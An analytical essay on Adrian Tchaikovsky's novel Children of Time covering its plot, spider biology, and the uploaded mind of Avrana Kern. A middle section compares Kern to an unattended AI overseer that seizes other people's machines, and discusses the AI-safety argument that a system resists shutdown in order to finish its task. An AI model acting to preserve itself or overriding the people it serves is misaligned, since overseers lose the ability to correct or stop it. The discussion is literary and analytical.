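# Adrian Tchaikovsky's Children of Time: Avrana Kern and the uplifted spiders

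## The novel, its story and where it came from

*Children of Time* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Adrian Tchaikovsky, which Tor published in the United Kingdom in June 2015. It follows, over several thousand years, a civilisation of intelligent spiders on a planet that human engineers had made habitable, and the last known humans, who reach that planet in a failing ship and want to live there. The book won the 2016 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the best science fiction novel of the year, and according to Locus' *Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2022) it is perhaps his best-known work. Three sequels feature other animals: octopuses in *Children of Ruin* (2019), crows and their relatives in *Children of Memory* (2022) and mantis shrimps in *Children of Strife*, which Pan Macmillan released in Britain in March 2026. The series also won a Hugo Award in 2023, though Tchaikovsky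 later disavowed the award because of a controversy over that year's ballot.

The plot depends on two stock science fiction ideas, uplift and uploading. Uplift, which the novel's characters call exaltation, is the deliberate raising of another species to human-like intelligence. An upload is a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer or another artificial substrate. In *Children of Time*, an uplift project affects the wrong animal, and an upload of the project's director watches over the planet for millennia, unaware of the mistake.

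### Uplift before Tchaikovsky

Uplift in fiction goes back at least to H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), whose title character uses surgery to turn animals into near-humans. These creatures recite a Law that forbids them to return to animal habits. In Cordwainer Smith's mid-twentieth-century stories, people make "underpeople" from animals to work as servants, and treat them worse than slaves until reformers change the law.

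The American novelist David Brin made the word "uplift" popular. His Uplift sequence began with *Sundiver* (1980), and its second and third volumes, *Startide Rising* (1983) and *The Uplift War* (1987), won Hugo Awards, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Brin, David*. Brin wrote partly to challenge the assumption that uplifted animals would be property. In his books, the older alien races keep the species they uplift indentured for a hundred thousand years, while humans give uplifted dolphins and chimpanzees nearly equal rights.

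The space station in *Children of Time* is called the *Brin 2* and is meant to uplift monkeys, so a tribute to Brin seems very likely, though this is inferred from the name. In *On the Origin of Portiids*, his essay for the book's release, Tchaikovsky never mentions Brin. He traces the idea to Dougal Dixon, who imagined the animals of a future Earth without people.

### The story

Doctor Avrana Kern commands the *Brin 2*, a station orbiting a planet twenty light years from Earth. It carries ten thousand monkeys in a lander called the Barrel. A second vessel, the Flask, holds an engineered nanovirus. The virus adapts to its host and should bring the monkeys to intelligence within a century or two. A volunteer named Sering is to stay behind in a small satellite, the Sentry Pod, sleeping until the monkeys' descendants can make contact.

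Accounts of the book differ on what the monkeys were for. Di Filippo (2019), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Children of Ruin by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, describes them as humanity's future partners, while Reboil's *Children of Time (novel)*, a fan wiki's chapter-by-chapter summary, describes them as labourers for colonists. In the opening chapter, most of which appears on BingeBooks' *Children of Time*, Kern has promised her backers "a race of uplifted sentient aides and servants", which is closer to the wiki's account. The French translation, Tchaikovsky (2018), *Dans la toile du temps*, also refers to servants and assistants. But Kern herself cares nothing for the colonists. She wants to see what society the monkeys would build when left alone, so she sees them as neither servants nor quite partners. The same chapter gives the Sentry Pod room for only one sleeper, whereas the anthropologist Fisch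 (2019), in *Revisiting a State of Nature*, counts two.

Sering turns out to belong to Non Ultra Natura, a movement that opposes uplifted animals, godlike computers and the re-engineering of humans. He goes to the engine core instead of the pod and destroys the station with himself and the crew aboard. Kern locks her colleagues out of the pod and escapes in it. The Barrel veers off course and burns up in the atmosphere with every monkey inside, while the Flask comes down gently and releases the virus. Kern has the pod upload a copy of her mind to keep watch, then goes into cold sleep to wait for rescue.

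Nobody comes to rescue Kern. Sering's attack was part of a much wider uprising, and the war that follows destroys the Old Empire, the civilisation of Earth and its colonies. The war's last weapon is a computer virus that shuts down life support wherever people depend on machines. According to Reboil's summary, the Sentry Pod survives because the virus had no provision for something as experimental as an uploaded mind.

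On the planet, the nanovirus works on creatures its designers had ignored, including a small jumping spider. Over many generations the spiders grow larger, hunt in bands, keep aphids as livestock and found cities. They also detect a radio signal from Kern's satellite, which transmits a set of mathematical problems as a test for the monkeys.

The *Gilgamesh* arrives after more than eighteen hundred years in flight, with about 500,000 people aboard, nearly all in cold sleep. Their ancestors had rebuilt a society on Earth after the war and a long ice age, but the melting ice then released the Empire's old poisons. Most of the human chapters follow Holsten Mason, the ship's scholar of Old Empire languages. He answers the mathematical problems and gets through to Kern, who refuses to let anyone land and sends the ship towards another planet. The commander, Guyen, decides to leave a colony on a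 bleak moon in the same system. Some of the people he picked for it mutiny, seize Mason and the chief engineer, Isa Lain, and head for the green planet in a shuttle.

Kern's laser cuts the shuttle in half as it descends. Ants, which the virus has also enlarged, attack the survivors with fire. A security party from the *Gilgamesh* shoots most of the remaining mutineers and recovers the two hostages. One woman escapes into the forest, but the spiders capture her. The ship leaves without her, and the spiders keep her for years and never realize that she can think.

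Between the two visits the spiders go through something like a compressed history of their own:

- They subdue the ant colonies that had been overrunning their cities, and learn to redirect them by chemical means, first for labour and much later for computing.
- A religion grows up around the source of the radio signal, which they call the Messenger.
- Plague nearly ends their civilisation. The cure teaches them to transfer inherited knowledge between living adults.
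- They send back the answers to the mathematical problems. Kern wakes, takes them for her monkeys, tells them she is their god and presses them to build machines whose descriptions they cannot follow.
- The cities of Great Nest and Seven Trees fight a war over the Messenger's demands and the mines needed to meet them. Fabian, a male in a society where females may kill males almost freely, wins it for Seven Trees in return for equal rights. Two years after Great Nest surrenders, somebody murders him.
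- Generations later a scholar sends Kern a picture. She sees at last that her monkeys are spiders, accepts them, and manages to make them understand that the humans will return.

The humans have fared worse. The planet Kern sent them to is covered in fungus, though the crew strip its old orbital station for technology. Guyen finds an upload machine there, gathers a cult and tries to copy himself into the ship. He dies in a revolt led by Lain, but a damaged copy of him keeps running in the ship's computers. Lain spends most of her remaining life keeping the *Gilgamesh* running, and her engineers' descendants grow up aboard. By then the ship is wearing out, and Kern's planet is the only place left to go.

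On the second visit the humans find a vast web of inhabited structures in orbit and receive an offer to negotiate. The chief scientist, Vitas, argues that the last of humanity cannot take the risk, and Lain agrees. The humans destroy Kern's satellite with the ship's weapons, although a version of Kern already lives on in an ant colony. Spiders cross open space, cut through the hull and bring down the crew with darts and an airborne agent. The darts and the agent, which look lethal, carry an altered piece of the nanovirus that makes the humans recognise the spiders as kin, and the fighting stops. The survivors settle on the planet, where Lain, by now very old, dies on the grass. In the last chapter a mixed crew of humans and spiders, including a descendant of Mason and Lain, sets out on a living ship, the *Voyager*, to trace a radio signal from another terraformed world.

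### One name, many spiders

The book reuses the names Portia, Bianca and Fabian, which come from Shakespeare, in every era, but each spider who bears one is a new individual with an ordinary lifespan. A Portia is usually a hunter, warrior or priestess and the main point-of-view character. A Bianca is usually a scholar, often in trouble for her ideas. A Fabian is a capable male with less freedom than his talents deserve. Reboil's cast list describes Portia as one female "whose personality persists" across generations. This is a fair account of how she comes across to a reader, but it is wrong about the character, because the Portias are separate individuals even though the spiders inherit knowledge.

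Within the story, reusing males' names eventually becomes a custom. In a passage from an early chapter, quoted in Sundarram's *Children of Time*, Portia does not call her male companion by name because females never do. Many generations after the war with Great Nest, the Fabian of the space programme is "just one of countless males named after the great liberator".

### Why a jumping spider

The first Portia in the book belongs to a real species, *Portia labiata*. She is eight millimetres long, has about sixty thousand neurons and is hunting *Scytodes*, a spider that spits venomous silk and eats jumping spiders like her. She plucks at the edge of its web, trying one false signal after another to see which will draw it out.

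Much of that scene matches real spider behaviour. Spider-eating jumping spiders send deceptive vibrations through other spiders' webs, and *Extended spider cognition* (Japyassú and Laland, 2017) describes how they learn to fit the signal to the victim. They send a small web-builder a signal that provokes a full attack on prey that isn't there, and a large, dangerous one a signal that draws it to the edge of the web without provoking a charge.

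Tchaikovsky studied zoology and psychology at university and had already written ten fantasy novels about insect-like peoples. He told Middletown Public Library's *Science Fiction Book Club* (2021) that he then read about *Portia* and its "uncannily complex behaviour", and conceived the novel as a thought experiment about how jumping spiders might have evolved, given the chance. On Lux Capital's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet*, he identified the prompt as the research of Fiona Cross, a psychologist in New Zealand. He had also taken from Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* the argument that chance played a huge part in evolution and that humans were not its inevitable result. He consulted the Natural History Museum in London about the problems of very large arthropods, and told Lewin (2019), in *Alien Minds, Alien Tech (and Spiders, Too)*, that passing remarks by people there gave him whole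 pieces of plot.

Cross recounts in *Comparative Cognition* that the research began by accident in 1987, when Robert Jackson and Stim Wilcox put a *Portia fimbriata* on a tree trunk below another spider's web in a Queensland rainforest. The *Portia* looked about and wandered off, and they assumed they had lost it. Later they found it on a vine above the web. It lowered itself on a thread and swung in to kill the other spider, without touching the web until it attacked. Laboratory work over the following decades confirmed that *Portia* plans such detours, including along routes it has never taken and with the prey out of sight for much of the way.

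If the spider keeps going when it cannot see its prey, it may be holding some representation of the prey in memory. Cross and Jackson tested this by showing spiders one thing, changing it, and seeing whether the change disturbed their behaviour, a method psychologists also use on human infants. Cross, Carvell, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, review two such studies, both on *Portia africana*, a relative of the novel's species. In the first, the experimenters replaced the prey during the trial with a different type, or with the same type facing another way, and changed nothing in control trials. They recorded what share of the spiders leapt at the prey. The spiders behaved differently when the type of prey had changed.

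The second study tested whether the spiders noticed changes in number. A spider climbed a tower, saw a number of prey, and then had to walk down and around to reach them, losing sight of them on the way. The experimenters sometimes changed the number before the spider could look again, and checked whether this made it less inclined to finish the detour. In their 2017 paper, Cross and Jackson reported that most changes involving one or two prey, such as one becoming two or two becoming three, had an effect. Changing three to four, or three to six, had no detectable effect. The spiders seemed to distinguish one, two and "many", a limit that Cross compares with that of human infants.

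Researchers disagree about how much thinking this requires. Some hold that a spider's body and web do part of the work the brain would otherwise do, a view Japyassú and Laland develop at length. Cross replies that the spiders have no silk to rely on in the tests of prey type and number. That seems a good answer for those tasks, but they fall far short of what the novel's spiders do. Tchaikovsky is careful here, writing that the first Portia "has no thoughts" and making what follows depend on the virus.

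Tchaikovsky wanted more than a clever wild ancestor. Because brains take a lot of energy to grow and run, he looks for species that would gain from having better ones, as he explained to Knych (2026) in *Adrian Tchaikovsky*. His candidates tend to sit in the middle of the food chain, where an animal has to catch some things and avoid others. *Portia* often has to do both with the same animal, because its prey can easily kill it. Biologists expect *Portia* to be flexible for a similar reason. It lives mainly on other spiders, which are scattered unevenly and behave in many different ways (*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*).

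Tchaikovsky applies the same test to the other animals on the planet. The virus also infects a tarantula, whose descendants grow bigger but hardly more intelligent, because an ambush hunter of that size gains little from thinking. *Portia* meets every requirement except that the real spiders are solitary, so the virus has to make them social before they can build anything together.

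## Avrana Kern, the copied mind that watches over the planet

Kern enters the Sentry Pod, which was Sering's post, unprepared. The biologists on the *Brin 2* expected the monkeys to need thirty or forty generations before they could make contact, and anyone sleeping that long should have worn special gear. When the pod's computer queries her identity and clothing, Kern overrides it because she means to stay only until a ship comes for her, though she ends up staying for thousands of years. In the opening chapter on BingeBooks, her distress signal needs twenty years to reach Earth and a rescue ship would travel at three-quarters of the speed of light at best, so the earliest possible rescue is nearly fifty years away.

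Kern uploads her mind as an afterthought. She first tells the computer to listen for a change in the radio signals and wake her when it comes, but the computer needs a more exact instruction. She starts to think through the developments at home that she would want to hear about, and realizes that a full list would amount to predicting the future. She asks for other options and learns that the pod can copy her mind into itself, and the copy could then decide, case by case, what she would have thought important. According to the notes on the upload feature, the copy will be imperfect, the pod's own system will absorb more and more of it over time, and the result may be more capable than Kern and the machine combined. Kern skims the caveats and tells the pod to go ahead.

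Kern sleeps in a tank while an uploaded copy of her mind keeps watch, with orders to keep outsiders away from the experiment. The pod also sends a set of mathematical problems to the surface. As Fisch describes the original plan, a correct answer would wake Kern, who would then welcome the planet's new people into the Empire.

### What the test measures

Mathematics is a sensible choice for a first message because the monkeys' descendants would share no language with the people who made them. A correct answer shows that somebody can receive radio, reason and transmit, but not who they are. The designers had no reason to worry about this, because they had stocked the planet themselves and thought they knew what would be living there.

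The first to pass the test are the humans aboard the *Gilgamesh*, not the inhabitants of the planet for whom it was meant. In Reboil's summary, Lain finds a second signal besides the distress beacon, Mason discovers the problems in it and advises caution, and the ship's leaders decide to send the answers anyway. The beacon then stops, but when the humans' drones approach the satellite, the pod takes control of all but one of them and nearly disables the ship as well. Mason saves the ship by playing the pod's own distress call back to it, and Kern speaks to the crew only after that.

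The spiders pass the test much later. This time the result correctly shows that the planet has intelligent inhabitants, but Kern assumes they are the monkeys she expects to find. More mathematics could not have corrected her, because intelligent monkeys and spiders would send the same answers. She finally learns of her mistake when a spider scholar works out that the Messenger is blind and sends it a picture.

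The test doesn't measure values either, so Kern could not have learned from it whether the crew of the *Gilgamesh* would leave her experiment alone or whether they deserved her help. She learns more about them by breaking into the ship's records to check Mason's account of what happened to Earth. The records give her good evidence that they are refugees with nowhere to go back to, but she still turns them away. "You are not my humanity," she tells Mason, in a passage that Fisch quotes. "You are monkeys, nothing but monkeys." However, she gives them star charts and access codes for other terraformed worlds.

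This refusal is consistent with Kern's attitudes before the upload, so it need not be a sign of madness or a bad copy. In the first chapter, awake and in good health, she already thinks of people as "bickering primates". She has no interest in the colonists she promised her backers, and the death of the monkeys touches her more than the death of her crew. The upload seems to have preserved these attitudes quite well, though she loses her grip on the facts.

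### How Kern declines

Kern's isolation begins when the pod wakes her, tells her that the war has silenced Earth and the colonies, and asks her for a command decision. From then on, nobody outranks her or can contradict her. She has recordings of Earth's last broadcasts, but the pod eventually overwrites them with logs of its conversations with the planet.

The equipment wears out too. By the time the *Gilgamesh* arrives, the pod has been running many times as long as the project should have taken. Mason hears two voices from it. Reboil describes one as precise and computer-like and the other as close to insane. Kern's body is also failing. When the spiders' answers bring her fully awake, Eliza, the pod's computer persona, tells her that she can no longer survive outside the pod.

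By then she has also lost track of which experiences are hers. She remembers driving off human wanderers as if she had dreamed it, and has to work out that it really happened. It isn't clear who is remembering. SuperSummary's study guide *Children of Time* describes Kern's consciousness at this stage as a blend of her human self and newer AI traits, and a more precise description doesn't seem possible.

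The most important gap in Kern's memory is the death of the monkeys. Fisch writes that she cannot recall it because of the long cold sleep, the trauma of the attack and a tendency to dissociate. The first chapter complicates this explanation, because Kern orders the upload only after watching the Barrel burn up, so the memory was there to be copied. She also begins consoling herself at once with the thought that "we can always get more monkeys".

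Later she gets a second chance to learn the truth. As the mutineers' shuttle heads for the planet, Mason sends her video from the surviving drone, which a roughly metre-long spider had destroyed in the forest. Kern goes silent, then keeps believing in her monkeys for many more spider generations. When the truth does come back to her, she "slowly allows herself to acknowledge" it, in SuperSummary's words. This looks more like denial than erased data. The copy may have been imperfect and the memory damaged, but Kern also had a strong reason to avoid the truth, since without the monkeys she had been guarding nothing.

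### Who or what is Eliza?

Readers disagree about where Eliza comes from. According to Fisch, the upload creates her as a second self, and Kern then struggles with her for control. In Kara.Reviews' *Review of Children of Time*, Kern instead "slowly melds" with a rudimentary AI already in the satellite. Reboil uses the name for the pod's systems in general.

The first chapter supports the second account. Before any upload takes place, the pod's computer queries Kern's orders, runs diagnostics and offers her choices. Tchaikovsky describes it as complex enough to "feign sentience, if not quite own to it". The upload then puts Kern into this machine and produces what he calls a "Kern-computer composite". The name Eliza does not appear in the chapter, so it could belong to the composite alone. Most likely, though, Eliza is the pod's computer, which nobody, including Kern, can cleanly separate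 from her after the upload. Fisch is still right that the upload made something new.

A late scene fits this reading. After the humans destroy the satellite, Kern speaks to Mason from the planet, where she now runs on a colony of a hundred million ants. When he asks to talk to Eliza, Kern replies that whatever Eliza was died with the satellite. Kern can evidently go on without Eliza, though she wonders what part of herself burned up with it.

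Fisch takes the name to be a reference to ELIZA, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. The reference suits a computer that can feign sentience, but it suits the composite less well because part of the composite really is a person.

### Guyen's copy, and Kern as an overseer

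Besides Kern's upload, the novel includes that of Guyen, the commander of the *Gilgamesh*. On the old station above the fungus planet, Guyen takes Mason alone to see a machine that Guyen cannot identify, while Lain listens in over Mason's suit radio. Mason works out that it is an emergency upload facility and later tells Lain. He already knows one uploaded mind, Kern, and according to SuperSummary, he fears that Guyen would make a worse one.

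When Mason next meets him, Guyen is ancient and machines are keeping him alive. His early attempts to upload himself to the ship failed, and he has been doing it a little at a time for years. He thinks only he can see the plan to save humanity through to the end. Kern had a similar thought when she chose the upload, that life would be so much easier if she could arrange everything herself. Mason finds Guyen almost sane until Guyen dismisses the people who died in the moon colony as traitors. Most of them had been in cold sleep and never knew he had assigned them to the colony.

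Kern copies her mind using a facility designed for the purpose, in a computer that could hold the result, while Guyen forces salvaged equipment onto a ship from a less advanced age. His copy wakes as he dies and starts taking over the *Gilgamesh*, and Lain's engineers spend much of their lives fighting it and repairing the damage. Kern faces no such resistance because nobody else is aboard her satellite.

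SuperSummary reads the pair as a warning about AI, particularly about "granting sentience to computers". This is slightly wrong in both cases, since neither computer becomes sentient by itself; a powerful person uploads their mind into it.

A better comparison is between Kern and an AI overseer, a system that guards a project for the people who set it up. Kern cannot list in advance every event that should count, so she leaves the decision to a system running a copy of her mind, which is supposed to share her judgement. She lets it change as it runs, relying on a forecast that the changes will be improvements. It has a laser and can seize control of other people's machines. The only person with authority over it is asleep inside it and depends on it for her life, so she cannot check whether it is still doing what she wanted. Anyone who left an AI system unattended for a long time would face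 the same decisions, and Kern makes them in a few minutes, expecting to be home within decades.

The comparison fails because the overseer's aims have a different source. Developers have to give an AI system its aims, and may do it badly, whereas Kern brings her own, including heading a pantheon, after a career lasting several natural lifetimes. When her upload defends the project at the expense of living people, it is doing roughly what the living Kern would have done. Her story is therefore of little use for understanding how a trained system might acquire the wrong goals, but more useful for understanding what happens when a system with fixed goals works from a false picture of the world.

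Tchaikovsky argues in Nautilus' *What We Misunderstand About Robots* that people are wrong to assume a reasoning machine would try to stop them turning it off. Animals fear death because the ones that avoided it left more offspring, but an artificial mind has no such history and, he says, would want to live only if somebody told it to. Kern would be an exception, because her mind is a copy of one that did evolve. She wants to survive, and as the satellite fails, she pushes the planet's inhabitants to build a workshop she can download herself into.

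The usual objection from AI safety is that a machine with almost any long task has a reason to keep running, even if nobody gave it a fear of death, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. Kern has this reason too, since she believes that her experiment depends on her. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour whether she keeps herself running out of fear of death or for the sake of the experiment.

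### Bodies and copies

The pod copies Kern by scanning her brain, but Tchaikovsky no longer thinks that would be enough to copy a person. In *Children of Strife* he writes that a self also includes the gut, the hormones and the microbes that live in the body. When Knych read him the passage in their 2026 conversation and asked whether he had changed his mind about uploading, Tchaikovsky replied that research on the microbiome and its part in human thinking was only just coming in when he wrote *Children of Time*. He sees most fictional uploads as modelled on the old science fiction idea of a brain in a jar, which assumes that the brain is all there is to a person. Copying the brain's electrical and chemical signals would produce something, he said, "but it wouldn't be a self in any way".

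The animals Tchaikovsky writes about gave him another reason for doubt. Jumping spiders and mantis shrimps behave in complex ways with very little brain, and crows seem to get more out of each gram of brain than humans do. He concludes that people have overrated the importance of their own brain size. That is a fair point, but it is weaker evidence that a human self depends on the gut.

Tchaikovsky still thinks uploading is conceivable if the machine also simulates the rest of the body. Some years ago he took part in a meeting of scientists and novelists, and his impression was that the scientists who discussed uploading were about evenly split on whether it would ever be possible. His memory of one meeting is too little evidence to judge the state of the science. If he wrote the novel now, he would "fudge" Kern's upload "in slightly different ways". The plot would survive the change, since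 a facility that could copy a brain could presumably simulate a body too.

Knych's group also asked when a copy becomes a person in its own right. Tchaikovsky distinguishes between a new person and a different one. A copy that is not in constant contact with the original is a new person from the start, even while the two are exactly alike. It becomes a different person as soon as it has an experience the original does not.

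The later books feature several copies of Kern. According to the recap at the front of the third novel, *Children of Memory*, as reproduced on BingeBooks, an uploaded "instance" of Kern travels to another star system on a ship crewed by humans and spiders. There she meets an alien microbe that stores its past experiences in its cells and has been devouring other creatures in order to know them. She persuades it to talk to them instead, arguing that if it devoured everything, it would be left with a universe of copies of itself. Other Kerns go elsewhere and become different from one another, and one in *Children of Memory* turns rebellious. Some later merge into what Tchaikovsky calls "gestalt Kerns", which combine the experiences of the copies that formed them. He compares this with the microbe, whose cells can also live separately, then join, pool their memories and still be a single mind.

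It is unclear how his rule applies to the Kern of the first book. The woman sleeps while the upload gathers experiences that she lacks, so the two should soon be different people. But she is wired into the same pod, and she experiences what the upload did to the human visitors as a dream. The satellite may already hold a small, unintended gestalt.

In an earlier talk with Knych, Tchaikovsky counted Kern among his half a dozen attempts at writing hive or distributed minds. He complained that science fiction tends to give such minds a ruler, whereas ants and bees reach decisions together. Kern wanted to arrange everything herself, so it is ironic that her mind ends up running on ants.

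### Kern and the ravens

Trust Unlocked's *Thought and Memory Without a Thinker* recounts a scene in *Children of Memory* in which one of these Kerns asks two ravens, Gethli and Gothi, whether they are conscious. The ravens come from a world where such birds live in bonded pairs and divide the work of thinking. One bird gathers and stores information, the other looks for patterns in it, and they pass fragments back and forth until they reach something like an answer. Kern wants a plain answer, but the ravens respond with riddles, Shakespeare and a formal denial that they are conscious. They hold that sentience is an illusion produced by any complex enough nervous system. In their view, either everything of that complexity is sentient or nothing is, and they favour nothing. When Kern loses patience and accuses them of quoting references, one of them largely agrees.

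Kern is an odd choice of examiner because she is a copied mind running on insects, and the ravens' argument applies to her as much as to them. Their denial that they are sentient is also weak evidence, since a creature that produces sentences without understanding them could deny sentience as easily as claim it. Tchaikovsky leaves open whether the birds are sentient.

Ezra Klein read the novel shortly after ChatGPT appeared and immediately saw a likeness. In his introduction to *Inside the Minds of Spiders, Octopuses and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an episode of his *New York Times* podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, he called the novel the best fictional account he had read of what it is like to deal with such a system, "and perhaps even be" one. He expected people to face the question of whether AI is creative long before they faced the question of whether it is sentient. The likeness is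 real, but Tchaikovsky cannot have had ChatGPT in mind, because the novel came out in Britain a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By 2026 Tchaikovsky was thinking a lot about language models, and he disliked them. He told Knych's group that their growth, and the "borderline fraudulent claims" people make for them, had rather soured him on some things in that area. This shows in his fiction. *Children of Memory* treats the people inside an alien simulation as real in a sense. In *Children of Strife*, a researcher named Alice searches a simulation for the truth about its makers, but it keeps showing her whatever she hopes to find, including whole societies that could not have existed. Tchaikovsky likened this to ChatGPT, which he said has "infinite confidence and zero actual knowledge" and produces "answer-shaped objects" when it has no answer. He told Nautilus that most of what people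 call AI isn't AI, and that the hype was probably setting real research back by ten or twenty years.

Language models do make things up with confidence, and Alice's simulation illustrates this well, but "zero actual knowledge" goes too far. The essay Trust Unlocked, which draws on hundreds of hours of building things with Anthropic's Claude Code, describes the model as more skilled than the writer, who complained instead that he had "all of its attention and none of its care". It would catch every typing error in a document but miss that two sections contradicted each other, or finish a coding task by ignoring a condition he had set earlier.

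That experience changed how he read the scene with the ravens. He argues that Kern thinks she wants them to admit to being sentient, but she really wants them to care about the answer, and they don't. One of them says the question is not important in the grander scheme of things. There are more than two hundred theories of consciousness and no agreed way to choose between them, so Trust Unlocked proposes setting sentience aside and asking whether a system will do what it said it would do.

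People can at least test that question, but whether a system cares may be as hard to establish from outside as whether it is sentient. Kern also gives reason to doubt that caring makes a mind trustworthy. She cares about her experiment more than anything else, so she sends half a million people away from the only good planet they have found.

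## How the spiders become intelligent and what they inherit

Kern did not design the nanovirus and only roughly understands it. She is not a biotechnologist, and when the project starts she knows the virus from specifications, simulations and a summary by expert systems. According to the opening chapter on BingeBooks, infected animals bear young with larger and more complex brains, bodies big enough to hold those brains, more flexible behaviour and quicker learning. The virus lives in the host's cells like an extra organelle (a working part of a cell) and passes to the offspring. It also detects infection in other members of the species, so infected animals breed with each other and the improvements build up. It keeps adjusting to its host until it has produced something that can "look its creators in the eye and understand".

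The designers assumed that the host would be a monkey. The virus avoids all other vertebrates, as Fisch explains, presumably because the designers wanted no rivals to the monkeys. The planet's mice therefore remain ordinary mice, which the spiders eat. But nobody thought to exclude invertebrates, which were there only to support an ecosystem for the monkeys. According to Reboil's summary, the conditions for switching the virus off were also designed for a primate host, so it never switches off in the spiders. Both mistakes were in the design before Sering's sabotage got rid of the monkeys, so even if the Barrel had landed safely, the monkeys might have had to share the planet with clever spiders.

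The virus infects almost everything it can, with very uneven results. The passages Sundarram copied from the novel describe several animals besides the tarantula. The spitting spiders that the first Portia hunted now hunt in packs themselves, and her descendants regard them as something between kin and prey. Mantis shrimps in the western ocean form a simple society and exchange gifts with the spiders at the shore. The ants acquire fire, glass and metal tools by trying things and keeping whatever works, though no individual ant or colony understands why it works.

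The ability to detect infection guides the spiders' breeding and also makes these solitary hunters recognise one another as kin and live together. Fisch treats this social effect as the real purpose of the virus, whose success he measures by the bonds it creates. In the opening chapter, however, the ability is intended for selective breeding, and the designers had little reason to add sociability for monkeys, which already live in groups. The spiders' society therefore looks more like a lucky side effect than the virus's purpose.

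The virus gives the spiders a feeling of kinship, which is much less than a moral code. Females still kill males, even though both sense that they belong to something larger.

### Understandings

Later the virus mutates in a way its designers never planned. It starts to write what a spider has learned into its eggs or sperm, so the young are born with that knowledge as instinct. Tchaikovsky explains that this works because spiders' brains are much more alike in layout than human brains, so a pathway copied from one can function in another.

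A spider can inherit anything a parent has learned. Each inherited Understanding may be a physical skill or a large block of knowledge, "ragged-edged with loss of context". The young spider lacks the experience that gave the knowledge its meaning, and spends its early life working out what it is for. Tchaikovsky's description covers both skills and knowledge, although Fisch holds that Understandings are techniques and not knowledge.

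Understandings soon become a form of wealth. Cities trade them, and peer houses, the groups of allied females that spiders live with, try to collect good ones. During the ant wars, a scholar named Bianca staffs her laboratory with males and sometimes mates with them to preserve what they have discovered together. Spiders usually believe that a male can pass on only the Understandings he inherited from his mother. Bianca is sure that males also pass on what they learn during their lives, and she chooses mates from her own crèche because they are more likely to carry useful Understandings. She expects others to copy her, and they do. After generations of this, the most powerful houses are inbred and have weak immune systems, and the plague hits them first.

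The cure comes from young spiders who survived in a plague city. A scientist named Viola finds that every spider's genetic "book" contains a second one, the virus. She and her colleagues make a serum from the virus and the immune spiders' genetic material, and test it on a Bianca of that era who is already mad with the disease. Bianca survives but has trouble speaking afterwards. From the serum, the spiders also learn how to give an Understanding to an adult, so they no longer have to wait for the next generation to pass on knowledge. A much later Bianca has used this method to become a chemist, astronomer, theologian and radio operator. She gives up skills as readily as she takes them on, and considers her capacity to learn the core of who she is.

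The engineer Boris Smus, in *Children of Time by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, contrasts this with the humans, who use cold sleep to stretch a few lives across the centuries. He wonders whether real societies should worry less about longevity and more about passing on what they know. Sundarram suspects, though, that the spiders' method slowed their social progress, because it is hard to condemn eating males when you remember doing it for ages. This seems right, since Understandings preserve bad customs as effectively as knowledge of chemistry, and a spider born with a belief may never have heard the arguments for it.

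In a hostile review titled *bloated scientific bullshit*, Bormgans (2022) objects both to a virus that can steer evolution towards intelligence and to DNA that carries memories. The second objection is more serious. Tchaikovsky argues in his essay on the novel's origins that spiders like his could conceivably evolve without the virus, given much longer. But his spiders give their young almost no care, so without inherited knowledge they would have had great difficulty building on what earlier generations learned.

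### How mathematics becomes a religion

Kern's signals are the spiders' only contact with a living maker. The ants pick up the signals first. A Portia scouting an ant colony sees the ants performing a kind of dance around a crystal, which one ant touches with a metal wire. The dance stops as soon as Kern's satellite drops below the horizon. Portia steals the crystal and takes it home.

The spiders learn the satellite's mathematical proofs by heart, later understand them, and treat the work as a civic and religious duty. The mathematics reaches them intact, because anyone who follows a proof can check it, but the reason for sending it is lost. Kern's people meant the problems as a test, but the spiders take them as a revelation from the Messenger and build a priesthood around them. When a Bianca first experiments with a transmitter that might send an answer, the authorities exile her for heresy.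 They allow an answer only after the plague, when Portia owes Bianca a favour and the city has accepted the idea.

SuperSummary argues that a religion founded on mathematics was bound to give way to science, since it had always valued inquiry. This fits the early period better than what follows. Once the spiders answer, Kern announces that she is their creator and god, and starts giving orders, which they have to take on trust because they can't check them as they would a proof. The Temple at Great Nest persecutes another Bianca, an astronomer, for teaching that the Messenger is a small metal object that anyone can see through a telescope. SuperSummary points out that Kern is now standing in the way of progress herself, though she had despised people who did that.

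Her orders are also meant for a different kind of civilisation. She wants the industry she knew, with metal machinery, computers and eventually spaceflight, but the spiders build in silk. Their first real weapon is a silk sling, their cities hang from silk, and they send messages along taut lines and draw power from the tension in them. Ants do much of their heavy work. Kern is puzzled that they have radio but apparently not the wheel. She has also forgotten that life on the planet is too young to have left any coal or oil.

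The instructions describe things the spiders have never seen, in words they can only partly read. Great Nest responds by trying harder to follow them. It needs more metal, and the city of Seven Trees has mines, so the two go to war. A few generations later, scholars have mostly given up trying to build what the Messenger describes. She threatens them and warns of a coming catastrophe, which they take for a crude attempt to make them work harder. The warning is true, because the *Gilgamesh* is coming back, but after so many impossible demands the spiders have little reason to believe it.

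The spiders eventually achieve flight, computing and spaceflight by methods Kern would never have thought of. They fly airships of silk and wood, compute with ant colonies and grow radios whose parts replace themselves. Kern's signals probably influenced their goals, if not their methods. Their great airship, the Sky Nest, rises above the cities partly so that its crew can talk to the Messenger without the Temple listening.

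### Fabian's bargain

The spiders don't learn from the virus, the Understandings or Kern that males deserve equal rights. The virus makes males and females feel related but doesn't stop females from killing males. The Understandings pass on the old customs. For most of the story, Kern thinks the spiders are monkeys and doesn't know that the females eat the males.

In Great Nest's early days, males mostly do menial work or wait on important females, and packs of young females hunt them in the lower city while everyone ignores it. This begins to change during the plague, when females flee into the wild and males, who are less able to survive there, tend to stay. They keep the city going, and some become guards and warriors because nobody else is left to do it. But by the time of the war with Seven Trees, a female may still kill a male for a good reason or after mating.

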